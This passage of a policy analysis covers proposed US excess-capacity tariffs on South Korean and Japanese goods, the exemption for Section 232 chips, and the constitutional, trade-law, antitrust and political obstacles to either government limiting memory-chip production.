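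The proposed tariff has much less to do with chips. The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026) reports that it would add as much as 2.5 percentage points for goods already paying a 12.5 percent tariff over forced labour. South Korea's rate could reach 25 percent if consultations fail or the country breaks its commitments. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026) gives the same 15 percent ceiling for Japan. Neither tariff would take effect before a hearing on 25 January 2027.

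Ahn Young-kook (2026), in *Chips and Cars Named for Excess Production but Left Out of This Tariff*, reports that the notice exempts semiconductors along with other goods covered by Section 232. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *USTR Proposes Tariffs of up to 15 Percent on Japanese Goods* (2026) describes the same exemption for Japan. But iNews24's *US Singles Out Honam Chip Cluster* (2026) says it applies to chips already subject to a Section 232 tariff. If so, ordinary memory might not qualify, because the January tariff covers only certain advanced computing chips. The final notice will need to specify which chips are exempt.

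These findings could give Seoul an opening to negotiate. The 1974 law lets the trade representative resolve a case through a binding agreement in which the other country phases out the disputed practice. Seoul could offer to slow its support for new memory plants in return for lower tariffs and, as an extra, relief on troop costs. Washington would then accept a Korean limit as the remedy for its own complaint, without endorsing a slowdown in AI.

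The exchange is unlikely, partly because memory is scarce. South Korea's trade ministry also says its policies follow demand and companies' own investment decisions. Lee Jong-hwan, a semiconductor engineer at Sangmyung University, told Lee Gyu-lee that the criticism reflects Washington's wish for more chip factories in the United States. An administration with that aim would want Samsung and SK hynix to build the same capacity in Texas or Indiana.

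If the companies stopped expanding in South Korea and built in the United States instead, the world would still have less new memory until the American plants opened. SK hynix broke ground on its Indiana packaging plant in August 2026 and does not expect to mass-produce HBM there until the second half of 2029. A supporter of a chip limit might accept a delay of that length, but American companies that buy memory would not, and they would have a strong case to put to a president who wants to stay ahead of China.

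### Who could order a company to make less

South Korea's government cannot simply tell Samsung how much memory to produce. Article 126 of the constitution bars the state from controlling the management of private companies, except under a law that meets an urgent need of national defence or the economy. The Price Stabilization Act lets the government direct production plans for up to five months, and the government used it to secure face masks in 2020. But the power is meant for shortages, when the government wants companies to produce more.

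Seoul has clearer authority over exports than over production. The Foreign Trade Act allows it to restrict exports to carry out a treaty, and South Korea exports most of the memory chips it makes. The National Assembly would almost certainly have to approve such a treaty, as it does each SMA. A new law could authorise a production ceiling directly, though chipmakers could challenge it in court and claim compensation for their losses.

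Japan's position is similar. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the cabinet require approval for exports in order to fulfil an international agreement. This power would suit a limit on chipmaking machines, because so many are exported, but it would not cover sales to factories in Japan. Japan's constitution also requires just compensation when the state takes private property for public use, although a court might not treat a sales ceiling as a taking.

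Japan's chip subsidies conflict with limits on output, because companies that receive support for advanced chip factories must keep producing for at least ten years and increase output when supplies are tight. Tokyo would have to change those terms before asking the same factories to produce less.

A voluntary agreement to limit output would be legally risky for the companies. South Korean, Japanese and American competition laws all ban rivals from agreeing to restrict output. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million for fixing DRAM prices. The US Justice Department would presumably not prosecute a limit that the US government had requested, but customers could still sue. A company has a better defence if its government compelled it to act than if it followed informal guidance, so the kind of guidance that Japan's trade ministry used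 in 1987 would be risky today.

Seoul could slow expansion without ordering any company to limit output. In June 2026 it announced plans for four chip factories in the south-west, an investment of 800 trillion won. It intends to spend 6 trillion won of public money on the site over four years. iNews24 reports that the United States, in its investigation, objected to faster permits and to new power and water supplies there. Seoul controls all of these and could delay them. But it says it plans no major change of policy, and an industry source expects the project to go ahead. A delay would also not affect existing factories, so output would not change until the date the new ones would have opened.

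Legal power would not remove the political difficulty. In *Linkage Diplomacy* (2009), the political scientist Christina Davis found that Britain and Japan, during their alliance of 1902 to 1923, offered economic benefits to strengthen the alliance but chose ones that would not hurt the ruling party's main interests. When legislatures became involved, they pushed governments to use the alliance to win economic gains. Her evidence covers one pair of countries in one period, but the pattern fits Japan's textile dispute, in which parliament voted unanimously against further restraint six months before Sato secretly promised it.

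According to Davis, memory chips would be among the last things a South Korean government offered, because they bring in more than half of the country's export income. The National Assembly would be more likely to demand lower chip tariffs in return for supporting the alliance. Japan could choose a few kinds of machine made by a small number of companies and compensate those companies with the money it saved on troops.
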